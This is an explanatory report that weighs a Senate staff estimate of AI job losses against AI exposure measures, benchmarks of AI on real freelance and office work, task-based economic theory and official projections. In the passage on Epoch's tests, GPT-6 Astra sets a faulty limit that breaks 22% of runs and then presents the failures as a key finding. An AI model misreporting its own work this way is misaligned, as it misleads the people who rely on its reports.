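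The researchers also reused the GPT-4 ratings from 2023 and varied only the credit given to tasks that need additional software. With no credit, 5.5 million workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5. The number rose to 36.2 million with the usual half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much unrealized potential one wants to count as exposure today. The Senate staff faced a similar choice when they decided how much a partially automatable task should count.

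The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* to accompany its projections for 2025 to 2035, and last updated them in August 2026. They sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, without estimating an absolute level for each. BLS combined five sources. Three estimate what AI could do, including the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, and two track what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for.

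BLS first converted each source's scores into percentile ranks, which show only what share of other occupations scored lower. It then took each occupation's median rank among the three theoretical sources and among the two usage sources, and used a clustering program to form the four groups from those two medians. Doubling every score in a source would not change the ranks, so this method avoids the disagreement over levels, but the categories cannot be added up to get a number of jobs.

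BLS says: "An exposure category is not a worker replacement estimate." It adds that the categories do not forecast employment or distinguish automation from augmentation. The theoretical sources behind the categories assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, which is now badly out of date. The five sources also overlap, since another theoretical source applies the 2023 rubric and the Anthropic measure uses the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks can count. Still, BLS had much the same kind of evidence as the Senate staff and concluded that this evidence could support a rough ordering of occupations but not an estimate of jobs lost.

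### Asking the workers

Some critics of the staff's method share their concern for workers. In *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the labor researcher Sophie Song asked why Senate staff had put their question to ChatGPT instead of asking workers, many of whom have unions that would gladly talk to the staff. Song gave truck drivers as an example. Song also found it ironic that a report written on workers' behalf left out their views, since one of the labor movement's main demands is a say in how employers use technology.

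Workers could have improved the ratings. A nurse knows which tasks fill a shift, and which ones look simple on paper but depend on noticing that a patient seems worse than an hour ago. Eloundou and colleagues had asked for this kind of knowledge in 2023. It is less clear that nurses or truck drivers can predict what machines will do in ten years, and they have a stake in the answer. It would probably be best for workers to describe the work and for people who build and test the technology to judge what it can do.

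The Senate staff could easily have weighted GPT-4.1's ratings by the estimated time workers spend on each task, instead of relying on O\*NET's core and supplemental labels. O\*NET already surveys workers about how often they perform each task, and Mouchel and colleagues use those answers to estimate how much of an occupation's time each task takes.

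## How AI performs when tested on real work

GPT-4.1 rated tasks from their written descriptions. A much harder check is to give an AI system the work itself and have people grade the result. For example, someone rating the task of drawing a floor plan reads a line of text and imagines the rest, while someone testing it supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, then opens the finished file. Testers of early AI agents did this and found that the plan didn't match the sketch. Lund and colleagues draw the same distinction between what AI can demonstrably do today and what annotators estimate it could do.

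The staff asked about the next ten years, but tests can cover only existing models. Researchers have repeated some tests since the report came out, and the results give some idea of how fast AI performance is changing.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that professionals have already completed, mostly for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

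The AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025, the month of the Senate report, the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables they reviewed, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos and simple data visualizations. They tended to be cheap jobs, and those Manus completed made up only 1.2% of the total price of all the projects.

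The best published score has since risen more than sixteenfold. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% at the time. The November score is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the jump as enough to conclude that the model can do work that AI previously could not.

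Some of the rise reflects better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers had added software and considerably extended the time limit, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

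The 41.3% score applies to a selection of projects, not to all remote work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and they lean toward multimedia because graders must be able to see or hear the result. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. The index therefore has little bearing on customer service representatives, who account for one of the largest job losses on the Senate staff's list.

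One of the center's side experiments is directly relevant to the staff's method. Because human grading is expensive, the researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human graders' overall verdict on earlier models. When it graded two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for human graders. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

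When different models rated exposure, nobody could tell which one had the level right. Here the AI judge could be compared with a human verdict, and it was two to three times too generous. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader would notice only by opening the 3D file. GPT-4.1 had no files to open when it rated tasks for the Senate staff, although this doesn't prove that its ratings were also too high.

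### Office work in 44 occupations

AI did far better in another test from the autumn of 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professionals in 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, chose well-paid occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. To measure that share, they had GPT-4o classify O\*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and weighted each task by relevance, importance and frequency.

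Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work. Each assignment takes an expert about seven hours to complete, on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client. For the main results, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by people and by models on 220 of the assignments, spending over an hour on each comparison. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognizable styles and Grok's work sometimes included its name.

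Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, where graders judged its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). A later variant, GDPval-AA, is less useful here because an AI judge compares models only with one another. It also ranks Claude Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.2, as Mowshowitz notes, while the Remote Labor Index puts Fable 5.2 far ahead.

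In October 2025, an analyst could have cited either 2.5% or 47.6% as the share of real work on which the best AI matched a professional, depending on the test. Both tests set a similar standard, so the gap most likely comes from the kind of work they included. Models at the time were much better at documents and spreadsheets than at video or 3D design. Project length seems to matter less. The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they had taken people, and the models did no worse on the long ones.

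GDPval also leaves out much of everyday work. Each task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary background, whereas real employees often have to find out what the problem is first. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval excludes physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. For an accountant, it might cover preparing a spreadsheet but not getting missing receipts from a client.

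The researchers estimated the savings from one realistic way of using the models, in which an expert asks the model first, reviews the result, tries again if necessary, and does the work personally if nothing is good enough. This could save time and money compared with an expert working alone, but it is augmentation, since the expert remains in the job.

### O\*NET tasks graded by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a research group at MIT, is the closest check on the Senate staff's ratings and starts from the same database of tasks, O\*NET. It reports early results from a survey that covers more than 10,000 of those tasks and over 40 language models. The analysis so far uses more than 17,000 evaluations on over 3,000 tasks.

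The researchers first had GPT-4 remove tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time needed, which excluded purely physical work. They then wrote examples of each remaining task and gave them to the models. People with experience of the job graded the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A score of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing, and 7 or more meant a manager would accept it unedited.

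This scale roughly corresponds to the staff's classes. An answer that needs editing resembles a task that can be automated with a human in the loop, and an answer that needs no editing is closer to full automation. The MIT study can separate the two, while the Senate staff combined them into a single percentage.

For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the estimated share of acceptable answers rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. With all the models pooled, including old and small ones, the researchers' fitted curve is:

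*Chance of an acceptable answer* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*x*), where *x* = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(*minutes a person needs*)

This gives about 60% for a three-hour task. The curves for higher standards give 49% for work of at least average quality and 25% for superior work. An employer who wants work as good as the current staff's average would therefore get it about half the time.

AI's average success rate ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the part of the work that involves text, so it doesn't mean that AI could do 73% of a mechanic's job.

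If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to give acceptable answers on 80 to 95% of these text tasks by 2029 and near-perfect results several years later. They call this a fast scenario because progress could slow. However, the newest models they analyzed, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. The researchers estimate gains of 8 to 11 percentage points a year, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 points in the 13 months after the index's release. The two tests cover different work, but the projection no longer looks especially fast as a forecast of capability alone.

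These results fit the staff's assumption that AI will be able to do a large part of many office tasks within ten years. They can't confirm the percentage for any occupation, because that would require matching the workers' grades to GPT-4.1's unpublished ratings task by task. Mertens and colleagues also warn that their success rates don't translate directly into shares of jobs automated, partly because of the cost of fitting AI into a particular workplace.

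### From single tasks to a working day

An AI model that does most of a task well may still produce work that nobody can use. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

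Some errors were serious. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models under test. A reader who saw only the write-up could have believed it. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that these two newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

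A larger test shows a similar gap. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, the leading model scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

Other researchers have begun to simulate whole days of work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents spend nine simulated hours handling changing duties while following an organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The test is closer to a job than a single assignment is, and the best result is high. But it is still a simulation, and even the best model failed to complete about 30% of the days, a rate few employers would accept from an employee.

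### Robots, kitchens and shops

Many of the largest job losses the Senate report predicts are in physical work, such as serving fast food, cleaning and moving stock. Tests of office work are almost irrelevant to these jobs, and there is much less evidence on robots.

General-purpose models can now control robots to some extent. RoboDojo tests how well AI systems control a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems designed to control robots on this test, according to the Anthropic announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. In a company video, robots it controlled also solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Anthropic writes that the model improved even on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

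Kitchens and shops are much harder settings. A simulated robot never encounters a greasy floor or a worn-out gripper. A shop has customers in the aisles and thousands of different products, some of them soft or fragile, and a kitchen adds hot oil, spills and orders that change by the minute. Even a robot that handled 98% of items correctly would fail with 10 out of every 500, and somebody would have to deal with those.

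The RoboDojo result suggests that progress in general models may carry over to physical work, perhaps rapidly. But a restaurant chain would have to buy, install and repair a machine for every kitchen, whereas a company can copy a software agent to a thousand offices in a day. The tests described here neither rule out nor come close to confirming that machines could replace 89% of fast food and counter workers by 2035.

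### What a year of change means for GPT-4.1's ratings

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, before any of these results existed. The staff asked it about the next ten years, so its ratings depend on an assumption about how fast AI would improve, which readers can't find in the report. If the staff had asked only what AI could do at the time, the ratings would already be out of date.

Results from the past year make the staff's high ratings for computer work more believable than when they were published, and some may prove too low. In October 2025, the best agent failed 97.5% of freelance projects, but that result is now a weaker reason to doubt the ratings. It is not clear that the ratings for cooking and cleaning have also become more believable. The 97 million figure combines both kinds of work, so better evidence about computer work does little to support the total.

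Employers have to consider cost as well as capability. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because only 15.8% of the attempts succeeded. The average professional charged $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per acceptable result, which is less than the price of the average project but more than that of the median one. Models are getting cheaper, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

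Those sums leave out the cost of finding the failures. Graders of the Remote Labor Index needed about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare each one with a professional's finished version, which a client who hires an AI agent instead of a professional would not have. Errors also accumulate over a job with several tasks. If a model gets each of ten independent tasks right 95% of the time, the top of the MIT projection for 2029, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. An employer could accept that rate for draft advertisements but would be unlikely to accept it for payroll.

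Test scores also don't determine who is liable for the mistakes that remain. When an accountant's error leads to a tax penalty, the client knows whom to blame and often whom to sue. If a model makes the same error, it is unclear whether the employer, the software company or the person who approved the work should pay. Until that is settled, some firms will keep a person in charge of work that a model could do.

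Adoption takes time even when a tool works. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy. Adoption can also begin with a small part of a job. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own daily work. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score high on these tests to change office jobs similarly, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

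## What economic theory says happens when tasks are automated

Even if GPT-4.1's ratings were right and employers automated wherever they could, the number of Americans with jobs in 2035 would still depend on factors missing from the Senate staff's formula, such as how much more people buy when prices fall and what new work appears. Economists usually study these questions with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo helped develop. The staff rely on the same two economists when they claim that automation has begun to destroy more jobs than it creates.

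### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In the task model, making anything requires a set of tasks, and each task goes to workers or machines depending on which can do it more cheaply. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, as when robots take over welding, an example that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) use in *Unpacking Skill Bias*. Three effects determine what happens to the demand for labor:

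- **Displacement:** workers lose the automated task, so the same output needs fewer of them.
- **Productivity:** costs fall, so people can buy more, which raises demand for the tasks that workers still do, in that industry and in others.
- **Reinstatement:** new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines.

*Change in demand for labor* = *productivity effect* + *reinstatement effect* − *displacement effect*

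The sum is negative when machines take over many tasks but save little money, and few new tasks appear. If a clerk costs $20 an hour, a machine that costs $19 displaces the clerk just as a $2 machine would, but it saves $1 an hour instead of $18, which leaves much less to spend on anything else. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies", and MIT News' *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* gives supermarket self-checkout as an example. Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI that does the same tasks.

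A fall in the demand for labor can reduce employment, wages or both. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the number of workers is fixed and all of them have jobs, so only wages can fall. Economists can use the model to identify which forces matter, but not to calculate how many jobs would be lost if a given share of tasks were automated.

### When the work gets cheaper

A hypothetical translation industry shows how much the effect of automation on jobs depends on customers. It has 1,000 translators, who each translate 100 documents a year at 10 hours per document. AI then halves the time per document. For simplicity, labor is the only cost, the AI is free, wages don't change, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price also halves.

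The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If it is constant at *ε*, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2^*ε*, and employment becomes 1,000 × 2^*ε* ÷ 2.

| Response of demand | Elasticity | Documents a year | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Hardly any | 0.2 | 115,000 | 575 |
| Doubles | 1 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| More than doubles | 1.5 | 283,000 | 1,415 |

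The Senate staff's formula always gives the result in the top row. How likely the other rows are depends on the product. Companies might translate far more manuals and emails if translation were cheaper, but few households would want a second tax return. Demand also has to respond more strongly to preserve jobs when labor is only part of the cost. If wages make up 60% of the price, halving the labor lowers the price by 30%, and purchases double only if the elasticity is about 1.9.

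Employment can grow for decades in work that software makes easier. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), US employment in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024, more than twice the growth rate of jobs overall. Some of that growth may have come from businesses moving work from their own offices to outside firms, so the figures don't prove that cheaper accounting caused it.

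Some of the gains appear in other industries. A company that spends less on translation can spend more on advertising or repairs. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) describes how lower prices and higher incomes can create work elsewhere, though workers may lack the skills for it or take time to find it. Because new jobs can appear in other industries, *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of the research, warns that studies of a few firms or industries cannot detect all of them.

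Studies that look only at firms adopting robots can also miss job losses at their competitors, which can make it look as if robots create jobs overall. MIT News describes research on French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, in which firms that were quick to adopt robots hired more workers while their competitors cut jobs. Total employment fell.

### Tasks only a person can do

Suppose AI later learns to do everything in the translation industry except check and sign each document, which a person must spend two hours doing. The price falls by 80%, because each document now needs two hours of labor instead of ten. The last column shows what would happen if no person had to check and sign the documents.

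| Elasticity of demand | AI halves the labor | AI does all but the check | AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 575 | 276 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1,415 | 2,236 | 0 |

The human check is a bottleneck because no document can reach a customer without it. While it remains, higher demand creates more work for people. With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry more than doubles its workforce even though machines do 80% of the original work. If machines took over the check too, no increase in demand would bring translators back. The staff's method would presumably treat the last 20% of tasks like any other 20%, even though those tasks can matter more for employment than all the others.

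A bottleneck can also make workers more productive. Economists describe this with the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of the result is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one task done badly spoils it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others.

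If a translator splits the day evenly between drafting and checking, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, overall quality is the product of the two, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine that drafts at a quality of 0.3 is worse than the translator, but it frees the whole day for checking, so overall quality rises to 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure measures that add up tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

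The order of tasks matters too, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). If AI can do five steps in a row, a person can hand over the whole sequence and check the result once. If the steps AI can do alternate with steps that need a person, somebody has to keep taking the work back. Two occupations with the same share of automatable tasks could therefore gain very different amounts from automation, even though the staff's formula would give them the same score.

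Pay also depends on which tasks remain. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that if a machine takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. The National Academies report a similar effect among London's taxi drivers, who once needed to memorize the city's streets. Their number has not fallen, but their earnings dropped by about 10% when Uber entered the market with drivers who navigate by smartphone, a loss that a count of eliminated jobs would miss.

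### The lump-of-labor dispute

ITIF accuses the Senate staff of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so an eliminated job is never replaced. It argues that AI lowers costs and that competition forces companies to pass the savings on as lower prices or higher wages. When people spend that money, it says, they create other jobs, mostly in existing occupations such as personal trainer.

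The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff never claim that the amount of work is fixed. That accusation applies better to their 97 million figure, which includes no new jobs. The staff argue that artificial labor "could also replace new jobs that could have been created", which could happen even in a fast-growing economy.

ITIF's argument depends on AI lowering costs and on companies passing the savings on. The first premise is safe, though a so-so technology may save little. The second depends on how much competition companies face. ITIF's evidence for it is that profits are only about 12% of national income, when they would be far higher if companies kept all the savings. That is a reasonable argument about the economy so far, but a few companies that controlled the best AI might keep more.

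The claim that people spend the savings is less reliable in the short run. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) points out that a company that lays off workers counts its own savings but ignores the sales that other companies lose when those workers spend less. If many companies made layoffs at once, total spending could fall before lower prices could raise it.

The disagreement is over whether the new spending would pay for human work. A bookkeeper's client who saves $50 could spend it on a personal trainer, which pays someone for an hour's work, or on a subscription to an AI fitness coach, which pays for almost no human work. ITIF's best evidence is historical. By its count, technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850, yet unemployment did not rise over most of that time, because the savings paid for more teachers, nurses and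 insurance agents. But earlier machines could do only a narrow range of things, so the historical record does not establish what happens when one technology can also do much of the new work.

In their reply, the staff don't estimate what the machines would cost, but machines would have to be cheaper than people as well as capable to take the new jobs. The staff's own figures also leave 60% of nursing jobs and 75% of personal care aide jobs in place, so more spending could still mean more work for people in those large occupations.

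### Whether new tasks have kept up

The staff support their pessimism with the claim that "labor-displacing automation outstripped new job creation" between 1987 and 2016, citing an MIT News article about *Unpacking Skill Bias*. According to the article, automation displaced 17% of jobs in the industries adopting it from 1947 to 1987, while new opportunities amounted to 19%. From 1987 to 2016, displacement was 16% and new opportunities were 10%.

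Those percentages are based on changes in labor's share of value added, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. They do not measure jobs, even though the article describes them that way. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 44 industries and counted a fall in labor's share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, if changes in wages and the cost of capital did not explain it.

An industry can have displacement in this sense and still add jobs. If its income doubles from $100 million to $200 million while its wage bill grows from $60 million to $100 million, labor's share falls from 60% to 50%. That would count as displacement of about 17%, even though the industry pays $40 million more in wages and may well employ more people. The US economy added tens of millions of jobs between 1987 and 2016.

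The finding supports part of the staff's case. It is evidence that new tasks don't automatically keep pace with automation, and that workers' share of income can fall for decades when they don't. It also suggests that the new work went to different people, since industries with more reinstatement shifted their demand away from college graduates before 1987 and toward them afterward. But the estimates are indirect. The researchers inferred automation from unexplained changes in income shares, which could also have other causes, such as moving production abroad.

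The staff also describe a much faster loss of jobs, 58% in ten years, whereas displacement in the later period averaged 0.55% a year. The data from 1987 to 2016 cannot be used to estimate how quickly new tasks would appear after a shock that large.

Job titles are a more direct measure of new work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans working in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles introduced since 1940.

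The evidence is much less clear over shorter periods. The same data show that job titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8% of work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000. Another researcher, Lin, used different lists of occupations and found that new work fell from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. Because economists cannot agree on whether new work was created faster or slower in the 1990s, nobody can forecast its creation with much confidence for the 2030s.

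### If AI can do nearly everything

Restrepo's later paper, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), studies the extreme case behind the staff's reply to ITIF, in which AI can also do any new job. It models an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. In the model, computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

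In this economy, machines eventually do at least part of every task that is essential for growth, such as producing energy or food. People may still have some other work to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. They also earn wages for work that machines can do, because computing power has other uses. Suppose the computing power needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods. An accountant who does the work frees that computing power, so an employer would pay up to $30 an hour, but no more, because a machine could do the work at that price.

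The limit on wages stays in place as the economy grows. If all the computing power in the economy can do as much work as all the workers, labor receives half of total income. If it can do 99 times as much, labor receives 1%, even if the accountant still earns $30 an hour. Nearly all the rest goes to the owners of the computers.

Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would be at least as high as before artificial general intelligence. In the proof, a group of workers sets up a zone without AI and produces things as they used to. If the wider economy paid workers less in total than they had earned before, moving some of them into that zone would increase output, which means the economy was not using them efficiently. Restrepo assumes that the zone would not have to compete with AI for land, energy or other scarce resources. The result applies only to the sum of all wages, so some groups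 could still lose a lot.

How suddenly workers lose income depends on what limits automation. If the main limit is computing power, workers move gradually to other tasks. If it is knowing how to automate a task, employers adopt each breakthrough immediately, and workers with the affected skill can lose income abruptly.

Other theorists change the assumptions and reach different conclusions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks need far more computing power than mental ones, so people might keep essential physical work for a long time, along with a lasting share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking AI output as a bottleneck that still needs people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews research on automation and jobs and concludes that mass displacement is not certain but that AI is not harmless either,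 because its effects depend on institutions, tasks, adoption and the time horizon.

This theory doesn't predict an unemployment rate. Restrepo's model assumes that everyone who can work does, even when machines could do every job. The theory therefore supports the staff's fear that the owners of AI will take most of the gains more than it supports their prediction of job losses.

### Comparing the losses with ordinary turnover

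Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, writes that roughly 4 to 6 million jobs are lost in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million separations in a decade. On that basis, the staff's figure of 100 million lost jobs would be between 14% and 21% of the turnover that would happen anyway.

But a separation is any end to a person's employment, including quitting and retirement, and the employer usually hires a replacement. A restaurant with 20 jobs that loses and replaces 15 workers every year has 150 separations in a decade and still employs 20 people. If it then installs ordering kiosks and cuts eight jobs, the cut equals only about 5% of the decade's separations but 40% of the restaurant's jobs.

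Turnover makes the adjustment easier. If the restaurant didn't replace people who leave, it could cut the eight jobs in a little over six months without firing anyone. The loss would then fall on people looking for work, who would find eight fewer openings.

The usual rate of job loss is a better comparison. ITIF reports that around 6% of US workers lose their jobs each year because employers downsize or close. It uses this figure to play down Goldman Sachs's estimate of 300 million jobs lost worldwide, which ITIF puts at about 1% of jobs a year. The Senate staff's figure looks alarming by the same comparison, because 97 million US jobs over ten years is also about 6% a year. If those losses came on top of the usual ones, the total would roughly double.

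### Why displacement is not unemployment

Forecasting unemployment from a displacement figure, even a correct one, requires knowing how long displaced people take to find new jobs. Displacement counts job losses over a period, while the unemployment rate measures the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job at one time.

If 97 million people lost their jobs evenly over ten years, 9.7 million would lose them each year. If each found another job after six months, about 4.9 million of them would be unemployed at any time, which is 3% of a workforce of 170 million. If the search took two years, the number would rise to 19.4 million, or 11%.

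How long displaced workers search for new jobs depends on factors the displacement figure leaves out, including how fast new work appears and whether they can do it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation, so searches could be longest at the start.

The unemployment rate can also understate the harm to workers. A 60-year-old bookkeeper who gives up looking for work isn't counted as unemployed, and neither is one who takes a job at half the pay.

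## Other forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the economy would add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, roughly the decade the Senate staff report covers. Employment would grow from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, or 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous ten years.

The gain that BLS projects is a net change in jobs, while the Senate staff's figure of 97 million includes only losses. Both would be right if machines displaced 97 million jobs by 2035 and the economy created 103 million others.

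### What the official projection assumes

BLS assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so it could not have projected mass unemployment, whatever its economists thought about AI. It derives the number of jobs from the number of people it expects to want work, minus a small allowance for people between jobs.

They also assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. In a technical note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) considers what would happen if AI made productivity grow faster. If output per worker doubled in every industry, the economy would produce twice as much with the same number of workers. The job figures would change only if productivity rose more in some industries than in others, and BLS writes that it has no data for estimating that. It also writes that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much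 faster than in the past.

The projected growth doesn't refute the Senate report, because BLS assumes that AI will behave like earlier technologies over the decade, an assumption the Senate staff don't share.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts its figures for particular occupations where it finds convincing evidence of change. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing, media, legal work and various business and office jobs as the main areas affected. In the 2025–35 projections, office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group. In the Senate staff's table, four occupations in that group, including customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks, lose 7.0 million. The two sources also disagree on the direction of change in computer work. BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%,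 while the staff have 54% of software developer jobs disappearing.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has projected both too many jobs and too few. It projected that the economy would add 15.3 million jobs from 2008 to 2018, but the economy added 10.0 million. BLS does not try to anticipate recessions, and that decade began with a deep one. A later BLS report, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32*, projected employment of 169.1 million in 2032, but employment had already passed that level by 2025.

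### Forecasts that allow for faster progress

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimate job losses and gains separately in *Workforce in motion* (2026). They write that over the next decade, automation could reduce demand for labor by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth in AI and the wider economy could create demand for more than 40 million. The 36 million figure is the closest match to what the Senate staff tried to measure, and it is a little over a third of their number.

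Most of that loss would not force anyone into a new occupation. If automation removes 100 accounting jobs in a city while business growth adds 80, only 20 accountants have to find another kind of work. Allowing for such growth, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, might have to change occupation. Their range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it reduces the demand for labor.

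Only about one in seven of these workers could change occupation with little or no retraining, and almost half would face large skill gaps, take lower pay or need additional credentials. The estimate of new jobs is less certain than the estimate of losses because it relies partly on jobs that nobody can yet imagine.

The Senate staff cite a 2023 McKinsey estimate that AI and related technologies could automate activities taking up 60 to 70% of employees' time. McKinsey's current estimate of how automation will affect labor demand works out to about 21% of jobs. The staff's own total, about 58% of US jobs, is much closer to the 2023 estimate, which measured technical potential.

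Economists who answered a large survey expected even smaller effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory.

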